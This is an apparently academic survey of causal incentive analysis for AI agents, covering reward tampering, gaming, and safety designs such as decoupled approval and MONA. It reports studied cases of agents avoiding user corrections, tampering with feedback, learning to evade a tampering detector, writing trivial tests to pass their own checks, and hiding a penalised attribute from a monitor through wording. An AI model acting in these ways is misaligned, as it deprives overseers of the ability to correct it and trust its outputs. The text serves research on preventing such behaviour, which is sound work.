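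For value of information, completeness was the hard part. If nothing blocks the path from $X$ to the utility, some model makes the utility depend on $X$, but that dependence may not help the agent. Knowing that people click more on Sundays doesn't help a recommender if the same post is best every day. The proof therefore has to construct a model in which the agent needs $X$ to choose well. According to Everitt and colleagues, Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt at a proof left this step out.

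### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable $X$ if some intervention on $X$ would change the decision. In symbols, $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise variables, where $D_x$ is the decision under $do(X=x)$. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to it. The agent does not have to observe $X$ itself. In the recommender, making an indifferent user moderate would usually change the label and therefore the post, so there is a response incentive on the original opinion as well as on the label.

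Deleting every information link from a nonrequisite observation gives the minimal reduction of a graph. The graph admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$.

Another example in the paper shows how response incentives differ from value of information. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant went to, which affects their education and in turn their grade. If the model is given the school, race has no value of information, because the school carries everything that race could reveal about the grade. But the path from race through school to the prediction remains in the minimal reduction, so there can be a response incentive on race. If the university withholds the school from the model, race can have value of information, but no path leads from race to the prediction,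 so there is no response incentive on it.

### Value of control

A variable has value of control if an agent could do better by choosing the function that determines it. This choice is the soft intervention described earlier, written $g^X$, and the condition is

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g^X}].$$

If the recommender could set everyone's influenced opinion to "polarised", it would get 900 clicks per 1,000 users instead of 606. A graph admits value of control for $X$ if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node.

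The minimal reduction matters because a variable can affect the utility by affecting what the agent observes. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who cares about his grass. The only directed path from the newspaper to the grass goes through an observation he has no use for, so he would gain nothing by controlling the newspaper. He would gain from controlling the weather, although he cannot.

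Value of control is a poor guide to behaviour because an agent can stand to gain from controlling something it cannot influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain by controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, even if it had no way to make the opponent resign.

### Instrumental control incentives

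An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can influence the variable and that this influence matters to its utility. The definition uses the nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$, the utility when $X$ takes the value it would have had under an alternative decision $d$ and everything else stays as it was. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are some observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ and some decision $d$ for which

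$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

The test of the influenced opinion in the recommender uses 1,000 users labelled "moderate", of whom 900 are moderate and 100 are indifferent. The optimal policy shows them all a political post.

1. Under this policy, 720 users become polarised, 180 stay moderate and 100 are still indifferent. They click $648 + 54 + 10 = 712$ times.
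2. Let $d$ be an apolitical post. It would have changed no opinions, so $O_d$ is "moderate" for 900 users and "indifferent" for 100.
3. Now combine the political post that the system actually shows with the opinions from step 2. The users click $270 + 10 = 280$ times.

The figures 712 and 280 differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinion. This difference also explains why the system shows political posts. If these posts didn't polarise anyone, they would get 280 clicks, and the system would do better to show apolitical posts, which get 500.

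The same calculation for the original opinion gives 712 both times, because the post cannot change what the user thought beforehand. The table shows the result for every variable except the decision. The values of information and control are in extra clicks per 1,000 users.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
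| Original opinion | 34 | Yes | 174 | No |
| Label | 106 | Yes | 34 | No |
| Influenced opinion | Not defined | No | 294 | Yes |
| Clicks | Not defined | Not defined | 394 | Yes |

A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. This criterion is sound because one variable can affect another only along a directed path. To show that it is also complete, let the decision be 0 or 1, make every variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but the utility is 0 if $X$ takes the value it would have had under the decision 0.

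### Tampering and gaming as incentives

*Agent Incentives* mentions Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective function or its human overseer. In the paper's terms, such a system would have an instrumental control incentive on the objective function or the overseer's behaviour. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) likewise treats reward-function tampering as a special case of an instrumental control incentive.

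The grid with the modifiable reward program fits this description. To analyse it with a single decision, we can treat the agent's choice of a whole policy as the decision. This decision affects the observed reward through both the positions of the objects and the program's setting $\Theta_t$. With everything in the goal area, the optimal agent's change to the program raises the observed reward from 1 to 3 per step, as calculated earlier. So the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $\Theta_t$.

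An agent can also have an incentive to leave the program unchanged. If the grid has a user but no parameter tiles, the optimal agent avoids the user and pushes both rocks into the goal area, for a reward of 2 per step. There is again an instrumental control incentive on $\Theta_t$, because visiting the user would change the settings and the same rocks would then give $-2$. This agrees with the definition by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, which counts avoiding a correction as tampering.

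But the incentive can exist without tampering. Suppose the reward program initially gives no reward for any object, and the agent can change it only by visiting the user, who sets the intended values. The optimal agent visits the user and delivers the diamond. It has an instrumental control incentive on $\Theta_t$, yet it does just what the designer hoped. To call an influence on $\Theta_t$ tampering, we also need to know which ways of influencing it the designer accepts. A modeller can put some of this information in the graph, for example by using one node for the user's corrections and another for edits that bypass the user, and check each node separately.

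Input tampering also needs a separate node. Every honest agent has an instrumental control incentive on the observation $O_t$, because moving a real diamond earns reward only by changing the program's input. To detect tampering with fake diamonds, we have to apply the criterion to the parameter $\Theta^O_t$, which determines how the observation depends on the state.

An instrumental control incentive also leaves out side effects, for which Carey proposes a separate concept, the impact incentive. An impact incentive exists if every optimal policy moves a variable more than a given distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. This requires directed paths from the decision to the variable and from the decision to a utility node, but the variable need not affect the utility. An agent that accidentally changes its reward program while pursuing something else would fall under this concept.

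Carey uses a simple learning system to show that the boundary between instrumental control incentives and side effects can depend on how we model the system. The system learns to estimate the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the next state lies on the path to its utility, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on that state. If we treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, and the estimate as its utility, any effect on the next state is a side effect. The physical system is the same in both models, and its influence on the next state can be equally harmful.

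In gaming, the agent affects its reward only through ordinary states. In the grid without a user or parameter tiles, where the program rewards rocks by mistake, all directed paths from decision to reward go through the objects' positions, so instrumental control incentives can exist only on these positions and on the rewards. If the program correctly rewards diamonds, the graph has the same nodes and arrows and every criterion gives the same result, so nobody can tell from the graph whether the agent will deliver the diamond or fill the goal area with rocks.

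Adding the intended reward $R^*_t$ to the graph doesn't distinguish the two cases. In both, it depends on the state and on $\Theta_*$ and has no arrow to the observed reward, so it changes none of the other results. The cases differ in the values of $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_*$, which the criteria do not use. The criteria do show that an agent in this grid has no incentive to change its reward program, whatever those values are. If its observed reward is high and its intended reward is low, the designer should look for the fault in how the program scores states.

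### Responding to the designer

A response incentive on $\Theta_*$, the setting the designer intends, does not show that an agent serves its designer. If the agent can see its reward program $\Theta_1$ and nobody will update the program, the path $\Theta_* \to \Theta_1 \to D$ means that the graph admits a response incentive on $\Theta_*$. But in the grid, where the designer swaps the two values by mistake, the agent collects rocks when the designer wants diamonds, and would collect diamonds if the designer wanted rocks.

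The graph also rules out value of information for $\Theta_*$ in this case, because the agent's observation of $\Theta_1$ blocks the only path from $\Theta_*$ to the observed reward. An agent that maximises observed reward and can read its own reward program therefore gains nothing by learning what the designer meant.

If the user can update the program later, $\Theta_*$ also affects the future settings $\Theta_2, \Theta_3, \ldots$. This opens a path to the reward, so $\Theta_*$ can have value of information. In the grid with a user but no parameter tiles, an agent that knows the user wants only diamonds will avoid the user, because it can get 2 per step under the wrong program and only 1 under the right one. If it learned instead that the user wanted both rocks and diamonds, it would go to the user and earn 3. The agent would use information about the designer's wishes to decide which corrections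 to accept.

The result means something different if the agent's utility is the reward that the human cares about. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) analyses a model in which a human suggests actions to an AI system that is uncertain about the reward. It shows that the suggestions can have value of information, which formalises an earlier claim that such a system can learn about the reward from the human's orders. Here the agent would use the information to serve the human better, since it gains nothing from a mistaken reward program.

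A response incentive on a correction or a shutdown button has similar limits. Everitt and colleagues say that such an incentive may be desirable, so that a system shuts down when asked. But an agent that sees the user coming and walks away is also responding. The absence of the incentive is more informative, because if the minimal reduction has no path from the button to the decision, at least one optimal policy ignores the button.

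### Possible incentives and optimal policies

The four criteria can rule out an incentive, but they cannot prove that one is present. In the recommender, suppose political posts polarise a share $p$ of moderates instead of 80%. Among 1,000 users with the label "moderate", a political post then gets $280 + 540p$ clicks, compared with 500 for an apolitical post. If $p$ is below about 0.41, the optimal system never shows political posts. Its clicks then don't depend on anyone's opinion, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinion. Above that share there is one, even though the graph is the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results also don't help compare the strength of different incentives.

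Ruling out an incentive also requires the diagram's arrows to represent real causes. The paper's appendix compares two drawings of the same situation. In one, the decision affects $X$, and $X$ affects the utility. In the other, the decision affects $X$ and the utility separately. If $X$ copies the decision, both drawings predict the same results for every policy, but only the first admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$. Finding out which drawing is right requires changing $X$ without changing the decision, or knowing how the system works.

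The definitions also require an incentive to hold for every optimal policy, so a tie can remove it. Suppose apolitical posts get clicks from 71.2% of users, so that users labelled "moderate" click on both kinds of post equally often. One optimal policy shows everyone apolitical posts. It doesn't respond to the label and gains nothing from anyone's opinion, so there is no response incentive on the label and no instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinion. Another policy gets just as many clicks by polarising moderates, and training could produce either. If training stops short of the optimum, the system could also polarise users when no optimal policy does.

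### Several decisions

The theorems in *Agent Incentives* cover a single decision. A reinforcement learning agent makes many, and treating its whole policy as one decision, as in the grid above, hides the step at which an incentive arises. In 2000, Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed a criterion for value of information with several decisions and proved it sound. Van Merwijk and colleagues later proved it complete, making it the first complete criterion for this setting. The criterion involves removing nonrequisite information links one at a time, in any order, until no nonrequisite links remain. Each removal may make other links nonrequisite. An observation can have value of information for a decision if and only if its link to that decision remains at the end.

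The proof for one decision fails here because a later decision can make up for information the agent lacked at an earlier one. Suppose the utility is 1 if the final action matches a random bit. An agent with one decision has to see the bit, but with two decisions, the second may be able to produce the match by itself, in which case the agent gains nothing by seeing the bit at the first.

Van Merwijk and colleagues get around this by giving the second decision a task of its own. The agent must name one digit of a hidden string and the digit's position, but it observes only the digit at the position it selected in the first decision. The position it names therefore reveals its first choice. The agent gets 1 for naming the digit correctly and another 1 if its first choice matches the random bit. It can be sure of both only if it observes the bit when making the first decision.

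The theorem applies to soluble graphs, in which the agent can always work out the best rule for a decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. Graphs in which the agent remembers all its earlier observations and decisions are soluble. The theorem doesn't cover the value of remembering past decisions. An agent can fix its first decision in advance, so it may gain nothing by observing that decision when it makes a later one, even if the link between the two survives.

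Van Merwijk and colleagues left the other three concepts to future work. Carey covers response, instrumental control and impact incentives, and uses a combination lock that opens at 9-9 to illustrate the difficulty. The agent sets the first digit in one decision and the second in the next. There is an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if the first is 9, because only another 9 opens the lock, but not if the first is 8, because the lock can then no longer be opened. Tampering can have the same structure, for instance if an agent must get into a computer before it can edit the reward program stored there.

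Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive. Each version considers either all policies or only the optimal ones, and requires the incentive to exist under either every policy considered or at least one. In the lock example, the incentive on the second digit exists under every optimal policy but not under every policy. The weakest version requires the incentive to exist under just one policy, optimal or not.

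To rule out all four versions at a given decision, we replace every other decision with a chance node and apply the single-decision criterion. For example, if no directed path leads from an agent's first action through $\Theta_2$ or any later setting to a reward, the agent has no version of the instrumental control incentive on the reward program at that step. If there is such a path, we can't tell from Carey's result whether the incentive exists under the optimal policies.

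For graphs that are not soluble, such as those of agents that forget important observations, even value of information has no complete criterion yet. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, study a proposed criterion that uses several conditions to show that an observation is useless. They prove that some of these conditions are necessary, so an observation that fails them can be useful. It is not yet known whether the remaining conditions are necessary.

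## Removing the causal paths that make tampering pay

The graphical criteria are most useful for ruling incentives out, so a designer can also work backwards from them, choosing an incentive to remove and then changing what the agent optimises until no directed path leads from its action through the reward process to its utility. Everitt and colleagues describe several such designs. They prefer these to isolating or encrypting the reward process because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences.

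### Judging the future by the present reward program

A standard agent at step $k$ maximises $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, in which the program installed at each later step scores that step. Current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code, replaces this with

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The present program now scores the whole future. The agent cannot influence $\Theta_k$, because it is set before the agent acts, and the diagram no longer has arrows from later settings to the agent's utility.

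One path through the reward program, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, remains open because the agent will choose its next action using whichever program it has by then. An agent whose program changes may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two versions of the design. A TI-considering agent takes the change in its later behaviour into account. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will always use its present program, although its later actions will follow the later program.

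The table applies the three objectives to the grid with the modifiable program, which at first gives $-1$ for a diamond and $+1$ for a rock. Each figure is the reward per step that an agent would expect from a plan, excluding time spent walking.

| What the agent does first | Standard | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks around the user, leaves the tiles alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Walks around the user, steps on the diamond tile | 3 | 1 | 2 |
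| Visits the user | 1 | $-1$ | 2 |

The TI-considering agent scores highest under its present program if it avoids both the tile and the user. If it stepped on the tile, it would later push the diamond into the goal area along with the rocks, which the present program scores as $-1 + 2 = 1$. If it visited the user, it would then deliver only the diamond, for a score of $-1$. So it preserves its program and delivers only the rocks, for a score of $2$. Preserving the program this way is still tampering, and the agent's intended reward of $-2$ per step is worse than the standard agent's $-1$.

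The TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will go on pushing rocks whatever happens to the program, so it chooses between the plans only by walking distance. The user stands directly below its starting tile and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the shortest route to the rocks passes through the user. The user then corrects the program, and the agent gathers the diamond.

Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions behind these results:

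- The reward program is private, meaning that it cannot directly affect the state. If other parties could read it, an agent might change it to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate.
- The program is uninformative about how the world will develop. If the user's reactions to a change would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent might change the program to see them.
- The reward is state-based, so a program that scores a future step looks only at the state and not at the program installed by then. A program that paid a bonus for its own replacement would break this assumption.

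If all three hold, the only incentive a TI-considering agent can have towards its program is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its program, because it plans as if its future self would not see later settings. This requires only privacy and state-based rewards. Which version to choose depends on whether the designer worries more about accidents to the program or about being unable to change it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions it goes on to take, are naturally TI-considering. The analyses also suggest that Q-learning, which learns as if its next action will be the best one, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

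### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid or seek a correction. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the agent would push both rocks into the goal area without ever going to the user. Uninfluenceable learning is meant to produce agents that plan for corrections without steering them. The agent learns its reward function from the user through a process whose expected result doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

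Direct learning is one way to remove the incentive to tamper with feedback. The agent's utility is $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, the intended reward, and the user's feedback serves only as evidence about $\Theta_*$. No arrow runs from the feedback to the reward, so the feedback affects the reward only through the agent's later actions. Under privacy and similar assumptions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as it can, then gathers the diamond.

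The design doesn't limit how the agent gets its information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The agent also never observes $\Theta_*$, so it cannot learn from experience how feedback relates to what the user wants. The designer has to specify that relationship, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

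The other way is to give the agent a counterfactual reward function. The agent predicts which settings $\tilde\Theta_t$ the program would have had if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy, and it maximises $R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$ in the actual world. This cuts the path from the agent's real actions to the reward settings. Suppose the safe policy in the grid is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have set the program to reward diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. It can learn how the user makes updates, so the designer doesn't have to specify this in advance. But the agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

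Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches in an agent whose reward learning is uninfluenceable but which is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returns the current program, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

These designs protect the reward program but not its input. An agent with four fake diamonds on its lens would still get four points from an unmodified reward program. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. A planning agent needs a predictive model, which summarises past observations and actions in a belief state $B_t$. The reward becomes $R(B_t;\Theta)$, so observations no longer go directly into the reward program.

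In the second grid, this can work because the lens starts clean and the agent can clean it again by trying to add a fifth picture. Tracking the real diamond helps the model predict what the agent would then see, and taping pictures to the lens does not move the diamond in the belief state. The design depends on such evidence, because the agent's beliefs cannot reveal whether it did the task if nothing in its history of actions and observations can.

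The agent could now tamper with its predictive model. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$, so a reward program written for one would encourage the opposite behaviour if used with the other. A TI-considering agent therefore has a reason to preserve its model, while a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence it. Gaming is still possible if the reward program assigns the wrong reward to some belief states.

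### Ignoring effects through a delicate part of the world

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the approach to any part of the world that they call delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They divide the state into a robust part $S$ and a delicate part $Z$, and cut the arrows into $Z$ from present and future actions and from the robust state. The agent then maximises

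$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

its utility from taking action $a$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, with $Z$ taking the values it would have had under a default action $\bar a$.

In their first experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into a river. A standard agent barges and collects 10. With the penalty of 11 that a designer might want for barging, it would score $-1$. The path-specific agent calculates its rewards as if the person will stay on the short route, so barging gains it nothing and it takes the long route. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, and then it took the short route. Because it has no incentive to control the person's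 position, it would have no reason to help them out of the river.

Current-reward-function optimisation is a special case in which $Z$ is the reward program and the agent's calculation holds it at its present setting. The counterfactual reward function is another, in which $Z$ behaves as it would under a safe policy. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt argue that all these designs share an assumption that earlier work had not acknowledged, which is that the delicate part is unlikely to be harmed by side effects. They call this stability, and compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives fumbling. They think the assumption may be reasonable for an isolated reward program.

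In a simulation, users of a content recommender became more interested in whatever topics it showed them, and the researchers treated these preferences as delicate. Across 100 random seeds, path-specific training reduced preference drift without meaningful harm to accuracy. Some drift remained, though even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some. The method also needs a simulator or further assumptions, since experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects over more than one step.

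An impact measure, which penalises an agent for changing parts of its environment, can give the agent an incentive to control those parts. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt distinguish their aim from keeping a state constant, and the path criterion shows why this matters. A penalty for changes in users' opinions puts those opinions on a directed path from the decision to the utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on them. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each user whose opinion changes, and 100 users would change their minds because of something they read elsewhere. The system can avoid a penalty of up to 100 by showing them posts that keep their opinions the same.

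The designer could instead penalise only departures from what would have happened without the system. The system would then have no reason to hold those 100 users back, but it would gain by steering anyone it had influenced back to where they would have been. The causal path remains, although whether the incentive is strong enough to affect behaviour depends on the numbers. Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty also discourages harmful side effects.

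### Decoupled approval in a simulated world

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues ran an early test of whether agents behave as these diagrams predict. They trained agents to collect apples in REALab, the simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback. Small apples gave a reward of 1, and a large apple behind a locked door gave 10 and ended the episode.

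Some of the agents received approval instead of a reward for each step. Approval is a score for how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. These agents were myopic, maximising only the approval for the current step. A myopic agent has no reason to set up opportunities to tamper later, but it can still gain by pushing a block that is within reach. Decoupling is meant to remove this incentive too. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, performs one, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$.

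Suppose tampering adds an amount $c_{s'}$ to the feedback, where $s'$ is the state that follows $a$, and this amount is the same whichever action the agent asks about. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the true approval, the expected learning update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

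The last factor is always 0, so tampering makes no difference to what the agent learns on average. When the agent moves a block, the inflated score goes to whatever action it happened to ask about, and tampering itself gets no special credit.

The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. The returns in the table are true rewards.

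| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, trained on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent tampered, as predicted. The agents with ordinary approval tampered only when they came across a block on their way to the apples. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as an agent that had nothing to gain from it.

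The detector left the incentive to tamper in place. It caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent held out of its training data. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and by the end of training it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The Q-learning results show a limit of analysing objectives alone. When Uesato and colleagues left out a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, tampering rose from 12% to 19%, although the feedback function was the same. They conclude that the utility an algorithm optimises depends on more than its expected return. A diagram drawn from the feedback function would not have shown the difference.

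The experiment also favoured the method in some respects. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, whereas a human supervisor would make mistakes. Each result is an average over just two training runs. As the researchers acknowledge, the assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise its own approval specifically, as when an agent persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good. Kumar and colleagues add that tampering is less likely in REALab than in the real world, because the blocks are less integrated into the task than a human supervisor would be.

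### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, applies similar ideas to language models. The agent maximises $r^I + r^A$, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for an action and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's consequences.

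In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can affect the states and rewards of every later step, and the agent can have an incentive to control all of them. In the MONA diagram, the agent's incentives end with the current step. This removes an incentive for reward hacks that take two or more steps, whether by gaming or tampering. But it cuts the paths through which the agent would learn useful long-term plans from results, so its foresight has to come from the overseer. The agent can still have an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval of the current action.

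The researchers tested this in three settings, with the same supervision for MONA and for ordinary reinforcement learning:

- **Code and tests.** The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code, which it had to get past its own tests. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and a high observed return, but the code did badly on separate high-quality tests. MONA's agents got a lower observed return and did better on the separate tests.
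- **Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always matched the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Both agents avoided the monitor's penalty, but the ordinary agent hid the nationality in the wording.
- **Camera Dropbox.** An agent in a small grid had to push one block into a hole, and a camera would then end the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one block and push both in. The fully myopic agent did not.

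To check the loan result, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell greatly and MONA's did not, which shows that only the ordinary agent's decisions depended on nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it favored mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before this training, so the run doesn't support the idea that the monitor taught it to hide nationality.

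In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model made a loan decision from each summary, and the result determined the summary's approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone. This agrees with the causal analysis, because approval now depended on the action's consequences.

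Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. At the safest end, overseers predict how they themselves would finish the task. At the other end, they let the agent finish it in the real environment and use the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction and extension of the grid experiment, starts from this range. It also explains why MONA needs both of its parts. A short-sighted agent can still find hacks that earn immediate reward, and an agent that seeks approval over many steps can learn to influence the approval.

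### When the reward itself is wrong

None of these designs fixes a badly chosen reward. In the coding task, a MONA agent can still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the listed answers, because this takes only one step. It can also learn to tell users what they want to hear if their ratings reward this.

Even so, removing the incentive to tamper can make a bad reward easier to repair. In the grid, both versions of current-reward-function optimisation start with the same wrong reward program. The agent that protects its program ends up with an intended reward of $-2$ per step, while the agent that lets the user correct it ends up with 1. But users can correct only the mistakes they notice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that hacks within one step are often easier to notice than hacks spread over many, provided that designers keep each step small enough to evaluate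 accurately. They say this could be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and they do not know how small the steps would have to be.

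## Adding the learned decision rule as a node

Path-specific objectives, decoupled approval and MONA all change what training rewards, but the trained policy may not pursue the new objective. An ordinary influence diagram cannot represent this possibility because it assumes that the policy maximises the utility node.

In a diagram of CoinRun's training levels, a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right end are both optimal. The diagram has no node that records which policy training produced.

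*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a node for the learned decision rule. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant of the same graph to find out by experiment which parts of a system are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

### Variables and their mechanisms

A mechanised graph starts with the variables of an ordinary causal graph, called object-level variables, and gives each of them an extra parent, its mechanism variable. The mechanism variable determines how the object-level variable depends on its other parents. Kenton and colleagues mark mechanism variables with a tilde. For a decision $D$, the mechanism variable $\tilde D$ is the decision rule, which gives the probability of each action for each possible observation. For a reward $U$, the mechanism variable $\tilde U$ is the reward rule,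 which turns states into reward.

A mechanised graph can also have arrows between mechanism variables. The arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ means that some change to the reward rule would change the decision rule, even with every other mechanism held fixed. Causal models of natural processes usually leave out such arrows. For example, the way temperature depends on altitude does not change from one country to another, even though the altitudes do. An agent's decision rule can depend on other mechanisms because the agent chooses it based on how the rest of the world works.

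To describe that choice, Hammond and colleagues give each decision rule a "rationality relation", which lists the rules the agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. It can list several rules because the agent may be indifferent between them. One common relation lists the rules that maximise expected utility, but the modeller can instead use one that allows any rule within some margin of the best. A mechanised game therefore includes the procedure for choosing a policy as a replaceable part of the model, which an influence diagram does not.

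No arrow can run from an object-level variable to a mechanism variable, so a reward program that the agent can rewrite mid-task must be an object-level variable, like $\Theta_t$ in the tampering model. Its own mechanism then determines how the program changes in response to users and the agent.

### Interventions before and after the policy adapts

Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions by whether the agents can take them into account. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and the agents know about the change when they choose their decision rules. A post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable after the agents have chosen, and they keep the same rules.

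One of their examples is a job market. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to hire them. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard-working one. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the firm hires only graduates.

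Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm knows about the lottery before choosing its rule, it hires everyone, because graduates and non-graduates are equally likely to be hard-working and hiring is profitable on average, and the worker's expected utility is 4.25. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps rejecting non-graduates, and the worker's expected utility is 1.75.

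Kenton and colleagues explain the same distinction through repeated trials. A change to a mechanism applies in every trial, so an agent that learns from earlier trials can adapt to it. To measure a mechanism, the experimenter observes many trials after learning has settled. A change to an object-level variable applies to one later trial, so the agent cannot adapt to it.

### The mouse on the ice

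The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Its decision $D$ is to go left or right. Ice may make it slip, so with probability $p = 0.75$ it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise on the opposite side. Its final position is $X$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The object-level graph is $D \to X \to U$. The slip parameter $p$ is the value of the mechanism $\tilde X$, and the cheese parameter $q$ is the value of $\tilde U$.

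If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

If it goes left, the probability is 0.30, so it learns to go right. The table shows what it would learn under other settings.

| Slip parameter $p$ | Cheese parameter $q$ | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
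| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

Changing the cheese parameter from 0.9 to 0.1 reverses the mouse's choice, so there is an arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. Changing the slip parameter to 0.25 also reverses it, so there is an arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$. An experimenter who tried only 0.6 for the cheese parameter would have seen no difference, because going right is still the better choice. One can conclude that an arrow is absent only after trying every possible change.

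The mouse must also have the chance to learn about the change. If the mouse has learned to go right and the experimenter moves the cheese to the left for a single trial, the mouse will still go right and usually miss the cheese. That trial provides no evidence about whether the mouse's rule depends on where the cheese tends to be.

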